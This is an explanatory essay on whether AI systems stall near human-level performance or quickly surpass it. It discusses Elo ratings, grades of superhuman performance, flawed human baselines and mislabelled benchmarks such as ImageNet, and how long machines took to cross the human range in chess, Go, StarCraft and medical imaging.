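# Whether AI stalls near human performance or passes it quickly, and how the structure of the task matters

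## The argument that machines soon pass the people they catch up with

Researchers have long compared machines with people on single tasks, such as playing chess, naming the object in a photograph, driving through a city, and proving a theorem. On some of these tasks, machines reached human skill and kept improving until no person could compete, but on others they came close and then seemed to stall for years. Forecasters disagree about which pattern to expect when a machine next approaches human skill at a new kind of work, and much of their disagreement is about the task itself.

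Chess is the usual example of machines overtaking people. An IBM program beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs have kept improving since. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimated that it could match the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Their September 2026 release is up to 44 rating points stronger than the January release.

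Driving looked different in 2017, when the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that self-driving cars seemed to have stalled for a while at a level above the worst human drivers and below the best. That impression is now out of date in at least some cities, where the robotaxi company Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance. But the years when progress seemed to stall still need an explanation.

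### Kling's bet and its successors

The plainest statement of the overtaking argument concerns "centaurs", chess teams made up of a person and a program. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that such a team played better than the program alone, provided the person knew what they were doing. In Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live* (2017), he concluded that the human partner no longer added anything. His evidence was AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that started from random play, given only the rules, and within 24 hours was convincingly beating a world-champion chess program. His conclusion was an inference, since AlphaZero had beaten another program and not a team.

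Another economist, Arnold Kling, answered in *Computers win the race* that he would have predicted as much. His general rule was to bet that once a computer gets close to human ability at something, it will become much better within a few years. He explained, "Humans only get better slowly, and computers get better rapidly." Similarly, if you are running at nearly top speed and a creature is gaining on you, it will catch you and, if it keeps going, pull ahead. Kling was optimistic about self-driving cars for the same reason, unless governments made the roads and the rules as unfriendly to them as possible.

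The rule leaves unclear which human a machine must be close to. The human range, from a beginner to the best person alive, can be wide. Chess programs took about fifty years to cross it, so anyone who made Kling's bet when programs first beat beginners had to wait decades for them to beat the best players.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) went further than Kling. He wrote that it may take a long time to build a machine that can do a task at all, but that machines that reach human level then tend to outcompete people quickly, and often become much better than anyone "almost immediately". He gave Go as an example and attributed the pattern to hardware. Microprocessors run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons, and at the low end of that range a machine gets the equivalent of 11 days of thought every second.

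Hendrycks's argument differs from Kling's, although the two are often made together. Kling compares rates of improvement, while Hendrycks argues that machines already have advantages in speed, memory and focus but can't use them until someone writes good enough software. He therefore predicts a jump in performance once the software is competent. This fits Go, where a player benefits mostly from more time to think, better than it fits driving, where more time to think doesn't reveal what is behind a parked van.

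The most careful version makes the weakest claim. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from very capable systems. They assume that progress will not cease when a system reaches parity (performance equal to a named human comparator) with the most capable person at a task. They need the assumption because people cannot easily supervise a system that outperforms them. They support it with three claims:

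- Machines have already outperformed the best humans at several tasks, among them chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and predicting the shapes of proteins.
- AI systems are becoming more general, so the list of such tasks should grow.
- No principled argument shows why progress should stop at the level of the best human.

Their main evidence for the last claim, which they call "somewhat anecdotal", is that they looked for such an argument and did not find one. They add that several of the winning systems use methods quite unlike human ones, and that AI performance has closely followed the amount of computing used.

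A failed search is modest evidence, and it bears on whether progress stops rather than how fast it goes. If a system slowly passed the best human over thirty years, Shah and colleagues would still be right, but Kling would have lost his bet.

### Measuring who is ahead

This argument assumes a scale for measuring performance. For many tasks researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The score is often an error rate, the share of attempts that go wrong. Near the top of a benchmark, the error rate is more informative than the share of right answers. One reader complained under Kling's post that dictation software had reached 80% accuracy ten years earlier and still fell short of 99%. Closing that gap means cutting errors from twenty per hundred words to one, a twentyfold reduction that is easy to miss in the accuracy figures.

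Games have a better instrument. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76. Because the scale has no top mark, it can go on registering improvement long after a benchmark would have run out of questions.

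It also helps quantify "within a few years". Suppose a program trails a champion by 100 points and gains 50 points on them every year. It draws level after two years. Two years later it leads by 100 points and scores 64% against the champion, a clear but not overwhelming advantage. It takes another six years to lead by 400 points and score 91%. The program therefore needs eight years to go from level to far ahead, even though its progress never slows. How quickly a machine passes people depends on its rate of improvement as well as on the absence of obstacles.

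To measure the gap in chess, Shah and colleagues compare the best program's rating in 2024, 3643, with the highest any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The formula converts that difference into an expected score of 98.8% for the program. This figure is best treated as an illustration, because Elo ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players who meet each other, and programs mostly play programs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the same version of Stockfish a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, each for a variant of chess with altered starting positions. The figure of a thousandth of the thinking time is probably a better guide to how far ahead the machines are, though it comes from the program's own developers.

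### Four premises

Kling's creature has to do more than run fast. Written out, the argument that a machine near human level will soon be far above it needs four premises:

1. Machine performance on the task improves faster than human performance.
2. Nothing about the human level makes the next step harder.
3. More computing and more data keep turning into better performance on the task.
4. The task leaves room above the best humans.

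Each can fail, and different kinds of task put pressure on different premises.

The traditional argument that machines improve faster than people rests on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing. Shah and colleagues mention a doubling every 18 months, which compounds to roughly a hundredfold in ten years. They also cite estimates that the computing used in the largest AI training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that better methods halved the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. No population of chess players or drivers improves that fast. This first premise may fail for tasks that a machine can practise only in real time, unlike a game, which a program can play against itself through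 the night. A test car on real roads, for example, gets only one winter of practice a year.

Whether human-level performance is a special point for a machine depends largely on how the machine learns. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people did or said. Reinforcement learning trains it by rewarding outcomes, with no example to copy. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's first Go program to beat a champion learned partly from records of human games, but later versions reached that level through self-play alone. A system that learns purely by imitation has human performance as its target, while self-play training has no such target. Premise 2 is therefore weakest on tasks where human examples or human opinion are the only standard for a good answer.

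A reader of Kling's post brought up a graph that Paul Samuelson's economics textbook used to carry, which showed Soviet output gaining on American output and possibly passing it as early as 1985. Soviet output never caught up, and the reader did not say why. One way to gain quickly and then fade is to rely on copying the leader. If that was part of what happened to the Soviet economy, machines that learn by imitation may fade in the same way.

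The third premise, that more computing and data keep improving performance, separates rule-bound tasks from messy ones more sharply than the other premises do, and it is less secure for messy tasks. A rule-bound task has known rules, a closed set of situations and an outcome that a computer can score automatically. A messy task has an open set of situations, unwritten conventions, and feedback that is rare, slow or expensive. In chess, more computing lets a program examine more positions or play more practice games, and both lead to better moves. In driving, a faster processor lets a car analyse the same street sooner, but it does not supply an example of a mattress sliding off a lorry if the engineers have never collected one.

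Even in chess, more computing never automatically meant more skill. According to Marginal Revolution, the version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero considered 900 times more positions. AlphaZero had used its computing to learn which positions were worth considering. Premise 3 holds for a task only if somebody has found a method that turns computing into skill at it.

The room in premise 4 is headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance the task allows. Noughts and crosses has none, since two careful people always draw. Reading clear print aloud has very little. Chess turned out to have a great deal, though the remaining amount may be shrinking. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish's rating at the longest thinking times rose by 133 points in the 31 months to September 2020, and by another 135 in the next 65 months. The slowdown could mean that play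 is nearing the limit of the game or, equally, that the developers are running out of ideas, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

### The case for expecting a stall

The best counter-image to Kling's runner came from a commenter on his post. You are standing on top of a hill, and the creature starts at the bottom. It covers half the slope in the first minute, half of what remains in the second, and so on. It has come 94% of the way after four minutes and 99% after seven, but it never quite reaches you. According to the commenter, the runner is the right image if raw computing is the bottleneck, and the hill is right if the bottleneck is that nobody understands how brains cope "instinctively, immediately, and effortlessly" with messy surroundings.

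This seems to be the right place to locate the disagreement, but the hill example assumes that the human is at the summit, with no room for a machine to do better. If the human is instead 97% of the way up, the creature passes just after the fifth minute. A creature that halves the remaining distance every minute is also not slowing down in terms of error rate, which is what matters on a road. Anyone who predicts a lasting stall below an imperfect human has to claim that each halving of the errors takes longer than the one before. A respectable reason to think so is the long tail of situations that are each rare but together account for much of the remaining failure. Another of Kling's readers said roughly this about driving, arguing that programmers were concentrating on optimal conditions and that the last 10% of the hazards would be tough.

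Kurt Dietrich, commenting under the Slate Star Codex essay, instead thought that chips might not get much faster and that the easy gains were gone. He wrote that self-driving cars had not surpassed people as impressively as game programs because their engineers lack "the luxury of Moore's law". A phone could run a chess program able to beat the world champion, whereas AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needed 1,200 ordinary processors and 170 graphics processors. Other readers pointed out that a newer AlphaGo, which had just beaten the top-ranked player, already ran on a single machine. One added that its developers had cut the cost of training by a factor of about nine.

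Later in the same thread, then, the comment already looked wrong as a forecast about hardware. A better reading, which Dietrich did not quite spell out, is that driving lacks the luxury of automatically converting computing power into skill. For decades, a chess programmer could get a stronger program just by buying a new computer. A faster chip runs the same driving program, which still cannot handle the mattress. On this reading, the objection challenges premise 3 rather than premise 1, and better chips would not answer it.

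Alexander's own essay describes how AI could stall within the human range on a task that combines many abilities, such as driving. He thought self-driving cars were already much better than people at some of these abilities, such as reacting in a split second and not getting lost, but much worse at others, such as coping with ice or with an animal running into the street. Overall performance can average out to somewhere within the human range and stay there for a long time, because even faster reactions do little for a car that handles ice badly.

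Alexander was puzzled by how often the average lands inside the human range. A reader called alexsloat suggested that people only stage contests in which both sides have a chance, since nobody pits humans against computers at compiling spreadsheets or at political gladhanding. This is a good answer, but it also raises a problem for the overtaking argument, because the famous cases of machines overtaking people come from contests that people chose to hold, mostly games.

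The same worry came up a year later in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), which passed on a prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful partnership of human and machine would last more than ten years. A commenter objected that one cannot so easily generalise from "bounded-options full-information games" to all human endeavours. Gwern replied that Cowen and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov had generalised from the same games when they recommended such partnerships. That is a fair reply to Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection, which also applies to Kling's step from chess to cars.

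One of Kling's readers predicted that working driverless cars would remain five years away for at least another fifteen to twenty years. That was too pessimistic for the cities where driverless taxis now carry passengers. Whether Kling's "few years" was more accurate depends on when the cars first came close to human drivers, and on which drivers they are compared with.

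## What counts as human level, and as surpassing it

Whether an AI has surpassed human level can depend entirely on which people it is compared with. In 2014 GoogLeNet, a program that names the objects in photographs, made about half as many mistakes as one person who had practised the task and a third more than another. A test of Kling's rule therefore has to specify both the human comparator and the scale.

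### Four grades of superhuman

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four possible meanings of the word. Let *a* be the correct answer to a question, *c* the computer's answer, and *h*ᵢ the answer of person *i* in a group of *n* people. E is the average over all questions. Errors are squared, so large mistakes count for more than small ones.

- Weak: the computer's error is no larger than the average person's. $E[(a-c)^2] \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E[(a-h_i)^2]$
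- Medium: its error is no larger than that of the averaged human answer. $E[(a-c)^2] \le E\left[\left(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\right)^2\right]$
- Strong: its error is no larger than that of the best single person. $E[(a-c)^2] \le \min_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$
- Super-strong: its error is no larger than that of whichever person does best on each question. $E[(a-c)^2] \le E\left[\min_i (a-h_i)^2\right]$

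(Cunningham's printed version of the last formula picks the smallest signed difference before squaring it. That comes to the same thing as long as nobody's answer is too high, and the form above fits his description in words.)

Suppose two people guess the weights of two parcels. Person A is right about the first parcel and 4 kg too low on the second, and Person B does the reverse. Each has a mean squared error of (0 + 16)/2 = 8, so the error is 8 for both the average person and the best person. The average of their guesses is 2 kg too low on each parcel, for a mean squared error of 4. The computer is 1 kg too low on both parcels, so its mean squared error is 1, lower than all of these. But one of the two people was exactly right on each parcel, so the super-strong comparator has an error of zero, and the computer does not reach that grade.

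Here the averaged answer is harder to beat than the best person. If one person were a perfect expert and the other a poor guesser, the expert would be harder to beat, so Cunningham does not rank the medium and strong grades against each other. The super-strong grade is not always the hardest to reach either. If one person guesses 4 kg too high and the other 4 kg too low, their average is exactly right, so a computer could beat both people on every parcel and still be less accurate than their average.

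Which grade matters depends on why you are asking. An employer choosing between a program and a typical new recruit needs only the weak grade. The super-strong comparator is something like an ideal committee that always knows which member to trust. It matters to anyone who hopes a group of experts can check a machine's work. Cunningham thinks a system trained purely to imitate people can clearly reach every grade below super-strong, because it can average out their random errors and combine their specialities.

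### Where the 5% human error rate came from

The best-known human baseline in machine vision is for ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures where no guess matched the official label. Writers usually put human error on this task at about 5%.

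That figure is one person's score. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe obtaining it with an interface that Andrej Karpathy wrote. The interface showed a picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 sample photographs. Karpathy, who was also the main annotator, practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more at roughly one a minute, which is about 25 hours of work. A second annotator practised on 100 pictures and labelled 258.

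*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives a rougher measurement for people with no practice. Five people tried the same interface with no time limit, and they labeled between 74% and 89% of the pictures correctly.

| Human comparator | Human top-5 error | GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five people without training | 19% | not measured (6.7% on the full test) |
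| Annotator who practised on 100 pictures | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Annotator who practised on 500 pictures | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Either of the two annotators right | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The bottom row covers the 204 pictures that both annotators labelled, and is ImageNet's version of the super-strong grade. A sample this small can change the result. On those 204 pictures, Karpathy made 11 mistakes and GoogLeNet about 10, so the program would have narrowly beaten the better annotator. On the full 1,500, GoogLeNet made 102 mistakes and Karpathy made 76.

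Even an error rate of 5.1% is probably not near the limit of what people can do. Karpathy made 18 of his errors because he didn't realise that the right category was on the list, and without those his error rate would have been about 3.9%. Another 28 involved telling apart similar animals, such as the 120-odd breeds of dog, and Russakovsky and colleagues expected specialists to do much better on them. Nobody labels ImageNet for a living, so nobody knows how well the best people could do, even though the benchmark is often cited as a case of machines passing humans.

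### How a test can make progress seem to stall

Progress near the top of the scale looks small when measured by accuracy, as it did with the dictation software. A program that goes from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% gains nine points and then less than one, but its errors fall tenfold each time, so the two steps are the same size on a graph of the logarithm of the error rate.

A blogger's review of progress in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) reported that gains in image recognition seemed to be flattening out as machines approached or passed human accuracy. The blogger later added a correction saying that, measured by the logarithm of the error rate, ImageNet results had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

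The winning error rates that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists are 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. They give quite different pictures on the two scales:

| Period | Points of accuracy gained per year | Fall in the error rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 5.9 | 24% |
| 2012–2014 | 4.9 | 36% |
| 2014–2015 | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2015–2017 | 0.7 | 21% |

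Progress slowed in every period when measured by accuracy, but when measured by the logarithm of the error rate, it sped up until 2015, even as it passed the level of the trained annotator. It then slowed, so the slowdown after 2015 appears on both scales. Progress on another old test, reading handwritten digits, also slowed on both scales. The best error rate roughly halved within about five years of 1998, to 0.4%, and then took more than a decade to halve again.

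The choice of scale also explains some of the contrast between games and recognition tasks. Elo ratings are based on the odds of winning, while progress in recognition is usually graphed as percent accuracy. If a correct answer counted as a win, going from 90% to 99% would be worth about 417 Elo points, and going from 99% to 99.9% about 402. A chess program that made such gains would seem to improve steadily, while an image classifier that made them would seem stuck just below 100%.

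The logarithm doesn't help when people's judgement defines the right answer. If the person who labelled a test was right about 95 pictures in 100, a system that copies the labeller scores 100%, while one that is right about every picture scores 95% and so appears worse. Cunningham points out that many benchmarks work this way, which means "we wouldn't know when computers do pass us by".

Whether a machine can surpass all humans at a task depends partly on whether human judgment determines the right answer. An ordinary sentence means more or less what readers take it to mean, so a machine cannot understand it better than all of them put together. But whether a photograph shows a dog depends on what was in front of the camera, so a machine could in principle be right when every human is wrong. Cunningham suggests testing for this with new photographs of known objects, or with existing photographs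 blurred until people can no longer tell what they show. In both cases the tester knows the answer without asking an observer. When machines beat people on a test that people have labelled, he thinks the usual reason is that the machines are more consistent, or that experts wrote the labels and amateurs set the human baseline.

### When the labels are wrong

Careless labeling mistakes impose a further limit and also distort the error scale. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and the system never matches a wrong one. Cutting its true error from 10% to 1% then lowers the measured error from 14.5% to 6.0%, but cutting the true error tenfold again, to 0.1%, lowers the measured error only to 5.1%.

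ImageNet's organisers found about 5 wrong labels among the 1,500 pictures and estimated that 99.7% of labels were right. But in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators chose some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of pictures. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the public validation set. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also found that a third of the pictures show objects from several categories, though the original labels allow only one.

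The two groups examined different sets of pictures, but the gap between 0.3% and 12% probably has more to do with how they looked for errors. The organisers found their wrong labels while reviewing the mistakes of Karpathy and GoogLeNet, so they would have missed any wrong label that both had matched with one of their five guesses. Some of the errors are also hard to see. One photograph is labelled as a Saharan horned viper, so a system that answered "sidewinder" would have lost a point. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and concluded that it does show a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to the viper.

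*On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) suggested that an error rate of 3.6% was probably the ceiling, because an annotator's labelling preferences are harder to predict than the object in the picture, but that year's contest winner reached 2.25%.

The new labels suggest how systems get past such a limit. On pictures that show at least one valid category, the old label is wrong in 4,150 of 48,114 cases, so a program whose single guess always named something really in the picture could agree with the old labels at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02, a vision model trained on ImageNet's own categories, agrees with them 91.3% of the time despite making many real mistakes. Its scores on the separate groups of pictures imply that it matched at least 1,370 of the labels that Volkov and colleagues consider wrong. Some of those labels may be right, since the seven annotators were not experts on snakes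 or birds. The model had most likely learned the original labellers' habits as well as what the objects look like.

Label errors have their full effect on the score of a system without that training. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gains 5.1 points when the corrected labels replace the old ones, whereas EVA-02 gains 0.05. So bad labels can make a system appear to have stalled, and can also favour a system that has learned to reproduce them.

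Making a test harder can increase its share of wrong labels. Researchers often build a "hard" test by collecting the pictures that existing systems get wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures have wrong labels, and a system correctly identifies 95% of the rest. It fails on about 48 correctly labelled pictures and, if it never matches a wrong label, on all 50 mislabelled ones, so about half of the new test is mislabelled. If the system correctly identifies 99% of the rest, the mislabelled share rises to more than four fifths. Something like this seems to have happened to ImageNet-Hard, where *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels are wrong. That estimate relies on one annotator for part of the collection, and many of the annotator's answers were unclear. Still, a low score on such a test is weak evidence that machines have stalled.

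### Parity declared too early

Poor comparisons can also lead to premature claims that machines have surpassed people. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) made the first published claim to have beaten people on ImageNet, reporting an error rate of 4.94% against Karpathy's 5.1%. But Karpathy's rate came from a sample of 1,500 pictures, so his true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 6%, and a lead of 0.16 points establishes very little. The paper itself cautioned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Later systems passed 5.1% by a clear margin, so the claim was premature only by months.

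Language benchmarks had worse problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers had set the human scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks, and on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. The best systems beat the human score on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, and the human baseline ranked eighth overall. But the people and the systems had mostly not answered the same set of questions. On one set of yes-or-no questions, for instance, the people answered 100, about 3% of the number given to the systems.

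Pay and instructions were poor too. Human participants in one task earned $3.60 an hour. In another, people only had to judge whether each suggested answer was true or false, and they were wrong 18.2% of the time. Their pay was not reported. Workers on the first version of SQuAD were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. Some official answers were also wrong. One passage explained that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the answer key, it was bad to wash your hair with it.

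The leaderboard even mixed Cunningham's grades of comparator, so "superhuman" meant different things from one column to the next. For a task about word meanings, the human score was the average of several individuals' scores, which is the weak comparator. For most other tasks, it was the score of a group's majority vote, which is closer to the medium one.

Some systems had also relied on shortcuts. One well-known model was nearly as accurate as humans at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but researchers had shown that it did this by relying on telltale words. When they changed the examples so that these words no longer gave away the answer, its accuracy fell to chance or below. A question-answering system's score fell from 76% to under 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer appeared in its training data.

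Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, and that without properly run comparisons, nobody could claim that people were still ahead either. That seems right about the evidence of the time. The systems they examined are long out of date, so their findings don't show how a current model would do, but the faults they found in the baselines don't go away when the models improve.

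Machine translation had a similar episode in 2018, when Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese news stories put into English. Their raters had judged one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to compare whole documents, the translators preferred the human version. Someone who sees only single sentences can't notice, for example, that a name changes spelling halfway through an article. Antonio Toral and colleagues added that some of the Chinese text was itself a translation from English, which makes it easier to translate back. The original claim may have been fair for isolated sentences, but it did not hold for the whole documents that translators actually work on.

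### Human baselines in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals try to define the human baseline before anyone sees the scores. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to the machine and to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms. They prefer this to comparing the system with the sample's top scorer because one more participant could change the top score, which makes its uncertainty hard to estimate.

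The percentage of people a system outperforms is much more informative than a bare claim of human level, but its meaning depends on the task. Beating 99% of adults is impressive on everyday memory or attention. On reading X-rays, it might only mean that the system beats people who have never read one, since a thousand randomly chosen adults would include few radiologists or none. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. For specialised work, their method can show when a system outperforms most people, but not when it reaches the level of experts, where Kling's bet becomes interesting.

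Reporting has been another weak point. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, how much time they had and how their test differed from the machine's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports with the standard as a whole and found noticeable gaps.

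Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, often have no human baseline. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve such agents, is an exception. Two people attempted each task with a flexible four-hour limit, and the same procedure scored their work and the machine's. The machine did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. Two people is a small sample, and the best of hundreds would presumably have been harder to match.

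The participants could also use an AI coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agent they were competing with, so the agent was in effect compared with Cowen's centaurs. That is reasonable for a test of practical work, since few programmers now work without such help, but it changes what overtaking means. When a system passes a person who is using it, it shows that the person adds nothing, rather than that the system is better than an unaided person. People using AI also get stronger with every new model, so Kling's premise that humans only improve slowly no longer applies to them.

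## How long machines have taken to cross the range of human ability

People arguing about whether AI stalls near human performance or overtakes it tend to mix up three questions: how long a machine takes to cross the whole human range, whether its progress slows within that range, and whether it keeps improving after it passes the best person. These questions can have different answers, since a machine might take fifty years to cross the range without ever slowing down, or cross it in three years and then stop improving. Kling's bet concerns only the end of the crossing and what follows, while the dispute that prompted most of the measurements was about the whole crossing.

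### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people picture intelligence on too short a scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a much longer line, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end. He placed the idiot and Einstein close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He thought they might differ only by minor genetic adjustments, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is a much more distant design. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be way off to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved that end for things like the planet-sized computers of science fiction.

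The essay compares designs and doesn't predict how long progress will take. Readers turned its diagram into a prediction by treating it as a timetable. As Alexander put it on Slate Star Codex, an AI that reached the mouse's level in 2020 and the chimpanzee's in 2030 might, for all we know, reach the average person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Yudkowsky has since said that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that this had taken less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, or about five years.

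The timetable follows from the diagram only if a small difference between two brains would also be a small amount of work for an engineer. Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, thought this assumption was a mistake. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, she imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical. Some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl, perhaps because of a broken fuel tank. Mending a broken one takes an afternoon. But if you are building your own car from nothing and have just got it to two miles an hour, the similarity of the cars in the yard doesn't help, because even the broken car already contains nearly all the design work you still have to do.

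Slow human brains may be like the broken cars. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but new ones appear in every generation, so people vary in ability whether or not a better brain would be hard to design. Grace's extreme example was a dead brain, which can look very similar to a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of a dead human long ago, and nobody took that as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

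One of Grace's readers objected that computers might quickly become better copies of the same design. She replied that the best current AI is by definition the best design anyone has, and that it would be odd for a well-funded field to have a good design but only broken examples of it. Her reply was reasonable in 2015, but AlphaZero later complicated it by crossing the whole human range in chess within a day of training. The field had taken decades to cross that range, and most of that time went into finding the design and waiting for computers that could run it.

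### Six recorded crossings

The mutation argument only removes a reason to expect a fast crossing, so Grace looked to human performance for a reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gathers signs that people differ enormously in their performance at tasks they care about. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the top researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Even in running, where people's bodies have nearly the same design, the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

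Machines mostly took a long time to cross the range of human ability, as we would expect if the range is that wide. The table gives the crossing times from AI Impacts' pages on individual tasks, with the evidence for each date.

| Task | Crossing | Years | Evidence for the start and the end | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | 49 (1957–2006) | A rating of about 800 on an unsourced graph; the first machine rating above any human's | Up 656 points by July 2020 |
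| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 (before 1987–2017) | Informed guesses about early programs; a win over the top-ranked player | Further progress to at least 2020 |
| English draughts | Beginner to about the best human | About 38 (1956–1994) | A television demonstration; six draws with the world champion | Perfect play from the opening position by 2007 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 (1998–2018) | Private talks with people who write such programs; a 5–0 win over a professional | Better than 99.8% of players under human-like limits |
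| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | 3 (2012–2015) | The median of five people; one annotator's score | Slower gains to 2020 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | About 20 (1996–2016) | Agreement with specialists' diagnoses | Mixed results in a later comparison |

Chess has the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the time from the first complete chess program to when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any person has held. The first program already played like a human beginner, so chess programs spent almost no time below the human range. On these figures, programs gained 2,102 points in 49 years, an average of 43 a year. Over the next 14 years the top rating rose to 3558, an average of 47 a year.

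So the pace didn't visibly change at the human level. At those rates, a program takes about nine years to close a 400-point gap with the best human and another eight and a half to build a 400-point lead. These numbers are uncertain because the starting rating has no known source and programs earned their later ratings mostly against each other. But the early rating would have to be wrong by many hundreds of points for this to look like a stall near the top human level. Progress was also somewhat slower than Kling described, since "a few years" is too short to build a lead that size.

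The history of computer Go supports both sides of the dispute, depending on the level of play from which the crossing is measured. According to Slate Star Codex, the best program of 1997 won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015, no program was known to have beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. The crossing took more than thirty years from beginner level, but only about six months from the last level below professional play.

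The end date for Go is also an inference. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but winning one short match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies instead on the next version, which appeared that October and won 89 of 100 games against the May version. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 363 points. The October version would therefore have been better than Ke Jie unless the May version was more than 363 points worse than he was, which is implausible because it had just beaten him.

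The dates for draughts and StarCraft are weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes 1956 as the start partly because IBM's share price reportedly jumped after a demonstration to shareholders, which suggests that the program played at least passably. In 1994 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, drew six games with the program Chinook and then withdrew because he was ill, so Chinook took the title without beating him. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), on the fast-moving war game, measures from the first programs, which played the original 1998 game, to DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played its sequel. AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings, so the match did not show that it was better than the best player.

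Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, is the one case that looks like hovering. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says that automated systems needed about ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level, though the dates on the page are twenty years apart. There are two ways to go wrong here, missing the disease and raising a false alarm:

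| | Cases missed | False alarms among healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 specialists | 18% | 5% |
| First program, 1996 | 11.6% | 16.5% |
| A program from 2007 | 14% | 23% |
| A program from 2013 | 3% | 41% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 2.5% | 6.6% |

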